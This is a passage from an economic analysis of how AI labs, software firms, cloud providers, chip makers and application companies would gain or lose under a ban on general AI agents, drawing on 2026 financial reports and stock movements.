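Anthropic is also counting on general agents to do its own research. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes a progression from people writing all the code, through chatbots and coding agents, to agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. In a possible next stage, which it calls "closing the loop", agents could build and train new models themselves. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September.

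In its amended prospectus, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. thezvi, who read the first version, says closing the loop is the core business plan and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A prospectus has to list what could go wrong, so this one probably exaggerates the danger from rivals somewhat. Even so, the claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic would do well under a general-AI ban, because an agent that can build and train its own successor with little supervision is among the main things such a ban would prohibit.

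Anthropic's position on slowing down is consistent with this. By thezvi's account, it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. It does accept some delays, and disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reports. A ban would bind the whole industry, but it would also take away the profits Anthropic hopes to make from general AI.

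Anthropic's leaders could still favour a ban that made its shareholders poorer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of other people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company set up by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Outside shareholders could therefore complain, but would find it hard to stop Anthropic from supporting a ban.

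### When a lab would prefer the race

A simple example shows why some labs might oppose a ban while others favoured it. All the figures are invented and in billions of dollars. Several labs are racing to build general agents. The winner gains 4,000 and the losers earn nothing, and the race costs each lab 500 whether it wins or not. Under a ban, nobody races and each lab earns 600 from AI tools. A lab's expected gain from racing is

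chance of winning × 4,000 − 500

A lab expects more than 600 from the race only if its chance of winning is above 1,100 ÷ 4,000, or 27.5%. A lab with a 40% chance expects 1,100, so it opposes the ban, while one with a 15% chance expects 100, so it favours the ban.

The leading lab therefore has the most reason to oppose a ban, contrary to the lock-in argument. It might earn more than the others from tools, because it has more customers and computing power. But with a 40% chance of winning, it would favour the ban only if tools earned it more than 1,100.

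Whether a lab would gain from a ban also depends on the number of serious competitors. If five labs are equally likely to win, each has a 20% chance and expects 300 from racing, so all five would be better off under the ban. If there are only two, each has a 50% chance and expects 1,500, so both would oppose it. Baasch counted at least five frontier labs in March 2026, while Sacks saw a duopoly in September. If both were right, the leading labs' reasons to oppose a ban grew considerably in those six months. Labs also tend to be optimistic about their own chances, so more of them may believe they have the 27.5% chance needed to prefer racing than actually can.

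The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Chance of winning above which a lab prefers the race |
|---|---|
| Original example | 27.5% |
| The winner gains 2,000 instead of 4,000 | 55% |
| Competition cuts each lab's earnings from tools under a ban to 100 | 15% |
| Each lab must pay 300 of the 500 even under a ban | 20% |
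| Labs that lose the race still earn 600 from tools | 14.7% |

The fourth row represents contracts like Anthropic's. If a lab has to pay 300 for chips it can no longer use, the ban leaves it with 300 instead of 600, and the race becomes more attractive by comparison. If it had to pay all 500, the ban would leave it with 100, and even the lab with a 15% chance would have no reason to prefer the ban. Labs that have committed more money to the race therefore have more reason to oppose a ban, even if they now regret the commitment.

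The last row may be the most important. The original example assumes that general agents would destroy the market for the losing labs' tools. If losers could keep selling tools as before, racing would be much less risky, and a lab with a 15% chance of winning would expect 610 from it, slightly more than under the ban. The price competition described in the previous section suggests that followers do often earn something, but their products might be worth very little once a rival sold agents that could do most cognitive work.

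The example also leaves out the chance of a catastrophe, which is central to the Chicago economists' race model and would make a ban more attractive to every lab. It treats the 4,000 as if a lab would receive all of it at once, although the money would arrive over many years and governments might tax or limit it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, US export restrictions led Anthropic to disable two general models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers.

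Anthropic's quarterly accounts do not show what the suspension cost. Revenue in the second quarter, which ended that month, was still more than double the first quarter's. Growth then slowed, which could be explained by the suspension driving customers away or by customers disliking the Opus models that stayed on sale. thezvi says that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, partly because of the quality of its models and customers' concerns about how Fable retains their data. Rivals therefore probably won some business that would otherwise have gone to Anthropic. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports rising costs as well as slower growth, and a loss of customers would not explain the rising costs.

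The suspension is a poor guide to a general ban because it applied to only one company. A customer who lost Fable 5 could buy a strong model from OpenAI or Google. Under a ban on all general agents, that customer could not legally get one from anyone, and might stay with Anthropic and use a weaker product. Anthropic would keep more of its customers than if it alone were restricted, though each might spend less. The suspension was also less severe than a permanent ban, since Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.1, by September.

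### What a lab could still sell

Labs already earn large sums from products that a ban might permit. Most of what Anthropic sells helps people write software and do office work, and it could probably keep selling much of this if a person directed the model and checked the results, as Aguirre's proposal would allow.

These sales are profitable before research costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion. Tom's Hardware calculates that it kept 85 cents of each dollar after those costs, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. At least $5.9 billion of its computing costs went to training, research and internal use. Without that spending, its operating loss of $0.7 billion would have been a profit of about $5.2 billion, assuming the same revenue.

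Labs could serve customers with some of the chips they now use for research. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power, so it might sell more AI tools if it trained fewer models. It would also have time to adjust, because it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what it owes under its contracts in the following year.

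So a ban would probably not bankrupt Anthropic straight away, but its shareholders could still lose heavily. At the third-quarter rate of sales, 66 cents in the dollar comes to about $45 billion a year before salaries, research and other overheads. For the company to be worth $1.4 trillion, investors would have to pay about 31 times that amount. They might do so for a business that was multiplying its sales, but probably not for one whose most ambitious product was banned and whose other products were getting cheaper.

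This estimate also favors the ban by assuming that every current product stays legal, that cheap open-weight models do not force prices down, and that Anthropic finds a use for all the computing power it has ordered. A lab with few long-term contracts and little chance of winning the race would have much less to lose, and selling AI tools under a ban might well be its best realistic outcome.

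## The view that firms displaced by general agents would profit most

Much of what the labs hope to earn from general agents is money that customers now pay to other companies. For instance, a law firm whose agent does legal research may stop paying for a legal database. If a ban covered the agent, the database company might keep that customer. On this view, firms that sell narrow tools would gain the most, since a ban would also prohibit little of what they sell.

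Investors treated agents as a threat to these firms in 2026. Several times, they sold software shares after a lab released a new agent. They bought them on 14 September, after the lab leaders called for a slowdown. A Morningstar strategist told Asianet Newsable that the call had given software firms "a stay of execution". But several of the firms kept growing, and a ban might still allow the sale of many of the products that frightened their shareholders.

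### How an agent takes a firm's revenue

An agent can do the work that a firm's product used to do. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that reads and edits files on a user's computer and carries out multi-step tasks. On 30 January it added plug-ins, which set how Cowork does a particular kind of work and which data it uses. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* lists 11 at launch, including plug-ins for law, finance, sales and marketing. A company that has Cowork review its contracts may not want separate software for the job. A company may also write its own software instead of buying it. In *Anthropic's new AI tool sends shudders through software stocks* (Gold and Towfighi, 2026), an analyst at LPL Financial says investors are asking why anyone should pay for software that developers can now build in-house in less time.

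A firm can also lose revenue while its customers keep using its product. PYMNTS's *AI Pushes SaaS Toward Usage-Based Pricing* explains that for about twenty years, business software companies have mostly sold "seats", charging for each employee who uses the software. If a seat costs $100 a month, a customer with 1,000 support staff pays $1.2 million a year. If an agent lets that customer manage with 600 staff, the bill falls to $720,000, even though the software is as good as before and the remaining staff all use it daily.

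Software companies have responded by charging for the work that agents do. Salesforce first charged $2 for each conversation handled by Agentforce, its customer-service agent. Customers complained, and Salesforce now offers several ways to pay, according to Jacobs, in *Enterprise software experiments with task-based pricing in the AI era*. The software firm in the example would need 240,000 conversations a year at $2 each to replace the lost $480,000. That is 600 for each of the 400 employees who left, or fewer than three per working day, and a support employee usually handles many more. So the firm could come out ahead if it sold the agent itself, although it would also have to pay to run the model. If a lab sold the agent, the firm would lose the seat revenue and might get nothing to replace it.

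Agents can also cost a company money by shopping around for its customers. Muse, an assistant that Meta released in September 2026, buys things, books travel and fills in forms for its users. It could check every insurer's price when a policy comes up for renewal, or cancel a gym membership the user has forgotten. Insurers and gyms are not narrow-tool firms, since no agent can replace a policy or a treadmill, but they would lose the extra profit they make from customers who don't pay attention.

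### The sell-offs of 2026

Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) reported that by January 18, shares of companies that sell software by subscription had already fallen 15% since the start of the year, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had just had its worst week since 2022.

Share prices fell more sharply after the plug-ins. On 3 February Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, lost 15.8%, its largest one-day fall on record. LegalZoom lost 19.7%, RELX, the owner of LexisNexis, lost 14%, and FactSet, which sells financial data, lost 10.5%. The Straits Times' *An AI threat is causing a sell-off in software and advertising stocks* (2026) reports that Wolters Kluwer, another legal-information company, fell about 13% and the advertising group Omnicom fell 11.2%. Among makers of more general software, Intuit fell 11% and Adobe 7.3%,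 according to Asianet Newsable's *From ADBE To MSFT To CRM, Legacy Software Stocks Get Smoked*. That week the S&P 500 software and services index lost about $830 billion in market value during a run of six losing days.

Muse hurt the share prices of a different set of companies. In the first three days of the week of 21 September, banks such as JPMorgan and Wells Fargo lost more than 3%, the travel companies Booking Holdings and TripAdvisor more than 6%, and the New York Times 10%, according to *Meta's Muse rekindles fears over winners and losers* (CNA). Over the full week, the insurer Allstate fell 8.9%, the cable company Charter 12% and the gym chain Planet Fitness 14%, according to *AI whiplash jolts stocks as sentiment lurches from fear to greed* (The Business Times).

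Software shares fell again in November, but the cause is less clear this time. On the 17th Salesforce lost 9.5% and ServiceNow, which sells software for running companies' internal services, lost 6.6%, though Salesforce had published no new results. *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) mentions fear of agents, but also a series of prominent technology failures and fund managers selling software shares to make room for Anthropic's. If the last explanation is right, some of the fall is not evidence of whether agents will replace Salesforce.

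All these falls reflect what investors expected. A 16% fall could mean that investors expected a company's profits to be 16% lower from then on, or that they saw a 16% chance that it would become worthless. But Nick Dempsey of Barclays doubted that general models could replace industry-specific expertise, and Art Hogan of B. Riley Wealth thought that anyone who would trust Muse to manage their finances had probably never paid much to begin with.

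Investors also changed their minds. On 3 February Thomson Reuters shares were down about a third since the start of the year. By 2 November they were down only 6.3%, even though agents had improved. Nvidia recovered in a similar way in 2025. It lost almost $600 billion in value when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model, but later that year its value briefly reached $5 trillion, the first company to do so.

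### What the firms' sales show

If agents were already replacing these firms' products on a large scale, sales should have weakened. The latest results are in The Business Times' *Thomson Reuters posts higher Q3 revenue, lifts 2026 forecast* (2026) and in announcements by Salesforce (2026) and ServiceNow (2026).

| Company | Revenue growth over a year, latest quarter | Change in share price during 2026 |
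|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | 10% | −6% (to 2 November) |
| Salesforce | 13%, or about 9% without Informatica, which it had bought | −27% (to 2 December) |
| ServiceNow | 20.5% | −43% (to 20 November) |

ServiceNow, the fastest-growing of the three, lost the most value, probably in part because its shares were expensive to begin with. In early February they cost about 26 times the company's expected annual profit, compared with 15.5 times for Salesforce. The more investors pay for each dollar of this year's profit, the more they are counting on profits many years away, which agents put most in doubt.

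Customers don't seem to be deserting Salesforce or ServiceNow. Contracted revenue gives some indication of this, because customers who don't renew, or who renew for fewer seats, reduce it. At the end of October, Salesforce had $33.6 billion of contracted revenue due over the following twelve months, 14% more than a year earlier. ServiceNow's equivalent figure had grown by 20.5%.

Some signs are weaker. Salesforce's total contracted revenue, including later years, fell from $66.3 billion to $65.3 billion in three months, according to AskTraders' *Salesforce Beats Q3 Estimates but Stock Plunges After Hours*. *US-Softwarekonzern ServiceNow belastet* (Schneider, Köhler and colleagues, 2026) reports that ServiceNow forecast that growth in its contracted revenue would slow to 18.5% in the fourth quarter, and that its shares closed 27% lower after the results. ServiceNow's managers blamed technical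 factors, such as customers renewing early in the third quarter. Boursorama's *ServiceNow se fait étriller suite à ses prévisions* reports that Bank of America found the forecast disappointing even after allowing for those factors, but attributed it to the early difficulties of a new AI business rather than to a lasting fall in demand. Citi was more cautious and cut its forecast for subscription growth in 2027 to about 18%.

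Intuit may be the first firm to suffer real damage from AI. Its shares fell 12% in August after it gave cautious guidance, which raised fears that the harm from AI had become measurable, according to *Intuit Sinks 12% as AI Disruption Fears Spread From TurboTax to QuickBooks* (Moadel, 2026). But guidance is a forecast, and Asianet Newsable describes Intuit's results for the year just ended as solid.

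The new competition can also raise a company's costs before any customers leave. A Scotia Capital analyst saw "no evidence to date" that AI startups were slowing Thomson Reuters' sales. But the profit margin of the company's legal division fell from 49% to 46.6%, partly because of spending on AI and $22 million in severance costs.

So displacement is still mostly something investors expect. It would be slow to show up in sales figures, though, because many customers sign contracts for several years. Suppose every contract lasts three years and a third of them expire each year. If one in ten customers left as soon as their contract allowed, revenue would fall by only about 3% in the first year, and new sales could easily offset that. Jacobs adds that companies that have built their operations around Salesforce or Workday can't easily leave, since they would have to retrain staff and move their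 data. This protects the software vendors for a while, so good results in 2026 don't rule out bad ones in 2029.

### What a ban would restore

A ban would help a narrow-tool firm most if general agents would otherwise have made its products nearly worthless. The firm could keep selling its own agents, since an agent that only answers complaints or only prepares tax returns is narrow and would probably stay legal. It would also have years of customer records, and customers who find it hard to leave. Thomson Reuters has its own AI model, and in November was about to add the law firm Skadden as a customer for it. It might therefore depend less than other firms on what the labs were allowed to build.

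But the products that caused the sell-offs might be legal too. A lawyer who has Cowork draft a contract and then checks every clause is using AI under close supervision. Muse acts with less supervision, but shopping and booking travel are only a small part of cognitive work. If both products stayed on sale, a ban would protect narrow-tool firms from the future agents that investors fear, but not from the ones that caused the sell-offs.

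Supervised AI can also reduce the number of seats. In the earlier example, the customer needed 600 support staff instead of 1,000 because an agent did some of their work. It would also need only 600 if an AI tool that the ban allows helped each of them handle two-thirds more complaints, and the customer's software bill would fall by the same $480,000.

A ban could even increase competition for firms that sell narrow AI tools, because labs might move their spare computing power and engineers into those firms' markets, such as law, accounting, sales and customer service. The labs' success there would reduce the ban's benefit to the existing firms. Anthropic had started entering such markets without a ban. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* reported that it was introducing industry-specific tools that threatened companies building on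 its models.

Many narrow-tool firms also make money from agents. Salesforce's bookings for AI products rose 180% in a year, according to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. ServiceNow expects its AI contracts to be worth $1.7 billion a year by the end of 2026, about 11% of its subscription revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of this business depends on the labs. ServiceNow has expanded its partnership with OpenAI, and Sam Altman joined Salesforce's earnings call to discuss bringing ChatGPT to its customers. If a ban held back the labs' models, products built on them might improve more slowly.

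Salesforce has also begun to charge for the work that other companies' agents do on its platform. Some subscriptions include an allowance for agents acting for one employee, while Salesforce charges by use for agents that work across a whole organisation. This fits the argument of ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, that AI relies on business software and won't replace it. If he is right, general agents would be a valuable source of revenue for these firms, and a ban would remove it. McDermott has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the growth in ServiceNow's contracts is at least consistent with it.

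How much a firm would gain from a ban depends on what it sells. A company would gain a lot if it charges per user for something a general agent could do easily and has no good agent of its own, but one that holds records every agent needs might gain nothing, since it can charge for access to them.

### Why the firms might not act together

Even if most narrow-tool firms would gain from a ban, each would rather let the others pay for it, which is the problem Olson described. If a ban were worth $70 billion to each firm and cost one leading lab $500 billion (both figures are invented), it would take eight firms to outbid the lab, because seven would have only $490 billion at stake between them.

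If eight firms split a $500 billion cost equally, each pays $62.5 billion and still gains $7.5 billion overall. A ninth firm that pays nothing gains $70 billion. If there are exactly eight firms, each knows that the campaign will fail without it, so each has a good reason to pay. With twenty firms, only eight need to pay, but every firm would rather be one of the twelve that don't, so fewer than eight may volunteer. If a second lab with as much to lose joins the first, the campaign needs fifteen volunteers.

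The figures are the most that each side could rationally spend on lobbying, though nobody spends $500 billion on it. The lab has an advantage because it can decide alone.

For most firms, $70 billion is probably too high. Salesforce, one of the largest narrow-tool firms, says that buying back 133 million shares reduced its total by 14%, which leaves roughly 817 million. Those shares were worth about $157 billion at the closing price on 2 December. If a ban reversed all of the year's fall in the share price, Salesforce's market value would rise by about $59 billion.

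A firm of that size could still pay for a serious campaign by itself. If spending $200 million raised the chance of a ban by half a percentage point, the campaign would be worth about $295 million to Salesforce. But the same increase would cost the lab $2.5 billion, so the lab could afford to spend several times as much to offset it.

The firms are also trying to take customers from one another. The Information's *ServiceNow Builds an AI Weapon to Target Salesforce Customers* covers ServiceNow's effort, and Salesforce has introduced Maestro, a product that moves customers over from competing software, starting with ServiceNow's. Rivals can lobby together, as the tobacco companies did when they sought antitrust immunity, but these two would first have to agree on a definition of a general agent that left both companies' own agents legal.

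A firm may find it easier to make a deal with the company that sells the agent. Shopify's US-listed shares rose 11.4% in the week of 21 September after it said it would use Muse to process checkouts. PayPal, Stripe and Ticketmaster made similar arrangements. A firm with such a deal has less reason to want agents banned, and it may do better with agents than without them if its competitors don't have a deal.

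A firm can also block an agent without a law. On 23 September Insurify, a website that compares insurance quotes, blocked Muse. *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the company objected to Muse showing customers the price of a policy without its limits, deductibles or conditions. This is a reasonable concern, but Insurify also had a commercial interest, because an agent that compares insurance prices could replace a website that does the same. It could block Muse without any other firm's help, and it didn't have to share the benefit. Insurify wasn't asking for a ban on agents. It had launched its own app in ChatGPT earlier in the year, and it offered to work with Meta on a version of Muse that met its standards.

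## The divided interests of cloud, chip and application companies

Salesforce and Thomson Reuters mostly compete with the labs, while cloud companies, chip makers and application companies also supply the labs, buy from them or own part of them. A ban on general AI would therefore hurt nearly all of these companies. Some would also gain, because they sell products that general agents threaten or because they could spend less on data centres.

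### Hyperscalers

The three largest cloud companies each have a contract with at least one lab and own shares in one. In the table, contracted revenue means sales that customers have agreed to but the company has not yet delivered. The spending plans come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The contracted revenue figures come from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, La Gazette France's *La publicité ralentit chez Google* and, for Amazon, 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

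| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Contracted revenue, end of September | Share of a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $578 billion | 14.7% of Anthropic |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $677 billion | 24% of OpenAI |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $561 billion | 13.7% of Anthropic |

OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of what customers had contracted to pay the cloud companies, according to a calculation by The Information from first-quarter results, quoted in Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*. Anthropic's minimum commitments, listed in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, equal about 20% of Google's contracted revenue, 19% of Amazon's and 7% of Microsoft's.

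Microsoft depends more on OpenAI. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. That would be 37% of Microsoft's contracted revenue if OpenAI had not yet used any of it. OpenAI also brought Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 11% of Microsoft's sales, through cloud services and a share of OpenAI's revenue. Bloomberg estimates in The Business Times' *OpenAI accounted for likely 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, disclosures show* that OpenAI accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales in the year to June.

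A ban would not automatically cancel these contracts. Anthropic would still have to pay Amazon for any shortfall below its minimum, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. This would protect Amazon as long as Anthropic could pay and the new law left the contract in force. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could raise the risk of default on its financing agreements, as NDTV Profit reports.

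Amazon would be more certain to lose future growth. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double its current sales of $184 billion a year. Much of that growth would have to come from contracts customers have not yet signed, and a ban would give the labs less reason to sign them.

The hyperscalers' shares in the labs would probably fall in value too. At Anthropic's final IPO price of $83 a share, Google's holding would be worth nearly $150 billion and Amazon's about $160 billion. If a ban halved Anthropic's value, Google would lose about $75 billion and Amazon about $80 billion. Both holdings would still be worth far more than the companies had invested, which Hindustan Times puts at roughly $23 billion for Google and $18 billion for Amazon. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would lose $24 billion for every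 $100 billion that a ban took off OpenAI's value.

#### Spending less on data centres

A ban might offset some of these losses by letting the hyperscalers keep more of their cash. They and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026. Fitzgerald thinks spending will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027, barring "serious 'pacing'" of the market. The companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion.

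Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, expects that if progress slowed, these companies would "all stop building data centers and just digest what they have" (Roytburg 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell. Luria compares this to Amazon after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged as it built fewer warehouses and kept using those it had.

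The effect could be large for Amazon. In the twelve months to September, its operations produced $168.3 billion in cash and its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, so it must have spent about $211 billion on capital projects. If it had spent half as much and its operations had produced the same cash, it would have had about $63 billion left.

But a company gains from cancelling a data centre only if the data centre would have earned less than it cost. Investors who doubt the returns on AI might therefore welcome a ban. Jassy presumably wouldn't, because he sees a "clear line of sight to attractive financial returns", according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, also said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

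The hyperscalers also couldn't stop spending immediately. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. It had another $152 billion of other obligations, mostly leases that had not begun. Some of these are for energy and for goods that Alphabet will resell, but they would still limit how much a ban could save the company in the first few years.

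#### Protecting search and office software

Google and Microsoft also have older products that general agents might replace, which affects how much they want such agents to exist. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does if the invention destroys profits the monopolist already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect.

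Suppose Google earns $60 billion a year from search, and a general agent would earn its owner $100 billion a year but make search worthless (these figures are invented). Google would gain only $40 billion a year by inventing the agent, while a startup would gain $100 billion. A ban on the agent would therefore cost Google less than it would cost the startup.

This example assumes that search stays profitable if Google doesn't build the agent. If other companies are trying to build it too, Google may lose its search profits anyway. Suppose Google and a lab each have a 40% chance of getting there first. Each then expects to earn 40 from the race. Under a ban, Google keeps its 60 from search and the lab gets nothing. So the ban benefits Google by 20 and costs the lab 40, even though they were equally likely to win. Google would oppose the ban only if it thought its chance of winning was above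 60%.

Investors seem worried about search. Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, when analysts had expected 15%. It had grown by 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it published the results, which took $500 billion off its value. That is more than three times the value of its stake in Anthropic. Alphabet had also spent more cash than it took in, so search doesn't explain the whole fall. But if a ban reversed even a fifth of the fall, Alphabet would gain more than it would lose if Anthropic's value halved.

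A ban might help search businesses less than these figures suggest, because a chatbot that only answers questions would stay legal under Aguirre's definition. People could keep asking ChatGPT instead of Google, and OpenAI could keep selling advertising, which recently passed a billion dollars in revenue. The ban would mainly protect search from agents that do a whole task without their users visiting a search page, a danger that an analyst raised on Alphabet's October earnings call.

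Microsoft's office software shows less sign of trouble. Revenue from the cloud version of Microsoft 365 for businesses grew by 17% in the third quarter, as did revenue from the consumer version. Like Salesforce, Microsoft could lose subscriptions if agents reduce the number of office workers. But Microsoft also sells agents, and it now reports its Azure and business software results together as "Agents and Infra".

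#### Many similar models

A ban could also strengthen the hyperscalers' bargaining position with the labs. Jassy expects that within two to three years, six to eight models will each be able to do at least 95% of the work customers want, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Jassy thinks Bedrock, the service through which Amazon sells access to many companies' models, could become as large as Amazon's main business of renting out computers.

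A legal ceiling on capability would make it more likely that AI models become hard to tell apart and that the labs have to compete on price. This would hurt Amazon much less than the labs, because it charges for computing whichever model a customer chooses. Anthropic already depends on the three cloud companies for about half its sales, and its prospectus warns that they could favour their own models over Claude. Anthropic would be less protected against that if customers saw little difference between the models.

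Hyperscalers are the group most likely to split internally over a ban. Google's search division could gain, its cloud division would lose growth, and Google DeepMind would lose its most ambitious product. Microsoft's office and cloud divisions would have a similar conflict. Amazon probably has the least reason of the three to want a ban, because its cloud business has so much growth to lose and it has no search engine or office suite of comparable importance. But a ban could still protect its advertising business from agents that shop for people.

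### Chip makers and companies that rent out computing power

Chip makers would have much less to gain. A cloud company earns money from a chip for as long as customers rent it, but Nvidia earns money only when it sells the chip. Its sales therefore depend on how many chips its customers buy each year, rather than on how many they already use.

In a hypothetical example, cloud companies own 600,000 chips that each last six years, the useful life Alphabet generally assumes for its servers. The companies therefore need 100,000 replacements a year.

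| Growth the customers want in a year | Chips they order |
|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 |
| 25% | 250,000 |
| None | 100,000 |

If growth stops, orders fall by three-quarters, even though customers use as much computing power as before. Orders might fall further at first, because most AI chips are fairly new and don't need replacing yet. So a ban could hurt Nvidia badly without reducing the use of AI. This is why Luria expects a slowdown to hurt the companies that sell AI infrastructure far more than the hyperscalers that buy it.

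#### Whether AI tools could keep the chips busy

A ban might barely hurt chip makers if demand for AI tools grew quickly enough. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *frontier labs dont use most ai compute*, which estimates OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. Epoch AI says the labs' combined share may grow a lot, however. Amazon already earns well over half of its AI revenue from inference, which means running finished models for users.

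Suppose the five labs use 45% of the world's AI computing power and devote two-thirds of that to training, research and internal use, roughly as Anthropic does. If a ban stopped all of this work, 30% of the world's AI computing power would be idle. The remaining demand would have to grow by 43% to use it.

Customers might not take very long to use up the spare capacity. Azure's revenue grew by 48% in the year to September and Google Cloud's by 102%, although the labs contributed to both figures. The estimate is also pessimistic in one way, because labs could continue to train AI tools. But cloud companies would have little reason to order new chips until the spare capacity was used up, and even one year of weak orders would hurt a chip maker.

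An individual lab could take longer to fill its research computing with work for customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's customer work would have to grow to about three and a half times its current level to use the computing that now goes to research. The cost of serving its customers grew by a factor of about 2.3 in a year. At that pace, the shift would take about eighteen months, and probably longer if customers were less excited about the models that a ban allowed.

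Some investors think chip makers would be fine in a slowdown. *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) quotes Billy Leung of Global X, who says that pacing AI development "does not really change the money being spent on chips, power and infrastructure". Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets says new safeguards would bring investment in cybersecurity and AI monitoring, and projects already in development should protect makers of memory, networking and cooling equipment. Analyst Dan Ives expects other model developers to use the time to catch up, which would mean more orders from them.

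These arguments are weaker for a ban. Followers might buy chips until they reached the legal limit, but they wouldn't need many more after that. Leung's argument depends on companies continuing to prepare for more capable models that a slowdown has delayed. Under a permanent ban, they would have no such models to prepare for.

#### Companies with one kind of customer

A chip maker's losses would also depend on who its customers are. Broadcom relies heavily on Anthropic's ability to pay its equipment leases. Amazon and Google may come to share some of the chip makers' risk, because Google already sells systems built on its own chips and Amazon plans to offer its Trainium chips outside its own cloud at the end of 2027.

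Companies that mainly rent out AI computing power might be in even more danger, because few of them have an office suite or a search engine to fall back on. CoreWeave, one of the largest, had $132.5 billion of contracted revenue at the end of September, according to *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026). Oracle, which also sells database software, reported $664 billion that month (Moadel, 2026, *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*), nearly as much as Microsoft.

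Investors know how much these companies depend on the labs. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, rather than the $70 billion investors had assumed. OpenAI had not lost any sales. Investors had adjusted its figure upwards to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales made through cloud partners. Even so, CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6%, Broadcom's 5% and Nvidia's 3%. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the timing alone cannot prove the report caused the falls.

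The current shortage of computing power has helped these companies a great deal. A smaller one, IREN, says in NewsBreak's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript* that a leading frontier lab has agreed to rent its H100s, an older Nvidia chip, at double the original price, although chips normally get cheaper as they age. If a ban led the labs to resell computing time they no longer needed, IREN would compete with its own customers, and the price could quickly fall again.

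IREN is partly protected because one new customer on a five-year contract is paying about 90% of the cost of the chips in advance, and IREN says it has no obligation to keep expanding. A rental company that had borrowed to build data centres without such prepayments could go bankrupt. Hyperscalers might make this more likely, because Google and Microsoft now rent some capacity from other companies and could let those contracts expire before closing their own data centres.

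Chip makers and specialist renters therefore have the clearest interest of any group in this debate, which is to prevent a ban. Aguirre proposes a role for chip makers in enforcement, but it would not come close to replacing their lost orders. Because there are only a few leading chip makers, each also has enough at stake, by Olson's reasoning, to pay for lobbying on its own.

### Application companies

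Application companies such as Harvey and Cursor, a programming tool, usually build on models that a lab has trained. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that payments for access to models passed $37 billion in 2025, three times the previous year's total. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so most startups have little choice but to pay for access. Nine out of ten companies in the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, a startup investor, were built on AI from the start, and nearly all depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

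Those three labs also sell their own applications, and they pay much less for the models than other application companies do. Suppose a company charges $100 a month for a coding assistant and pays a lab $60 of that for the model. If serving customers costs the lab about 15% of its revenue, as it does Anthropic, the lab spends about $9 to provide the model. It could sell its own assistant for $60 and, before marketing and other expenses, earn as much from each customer as it did by supplying the model. The application company would have to give up its entire margin to match that price.

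A lab can also refuse to sell access to its models. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude, a model many programmers wanted, after unconfirmed reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. One of Anthropic's co-founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was about to join a rival.

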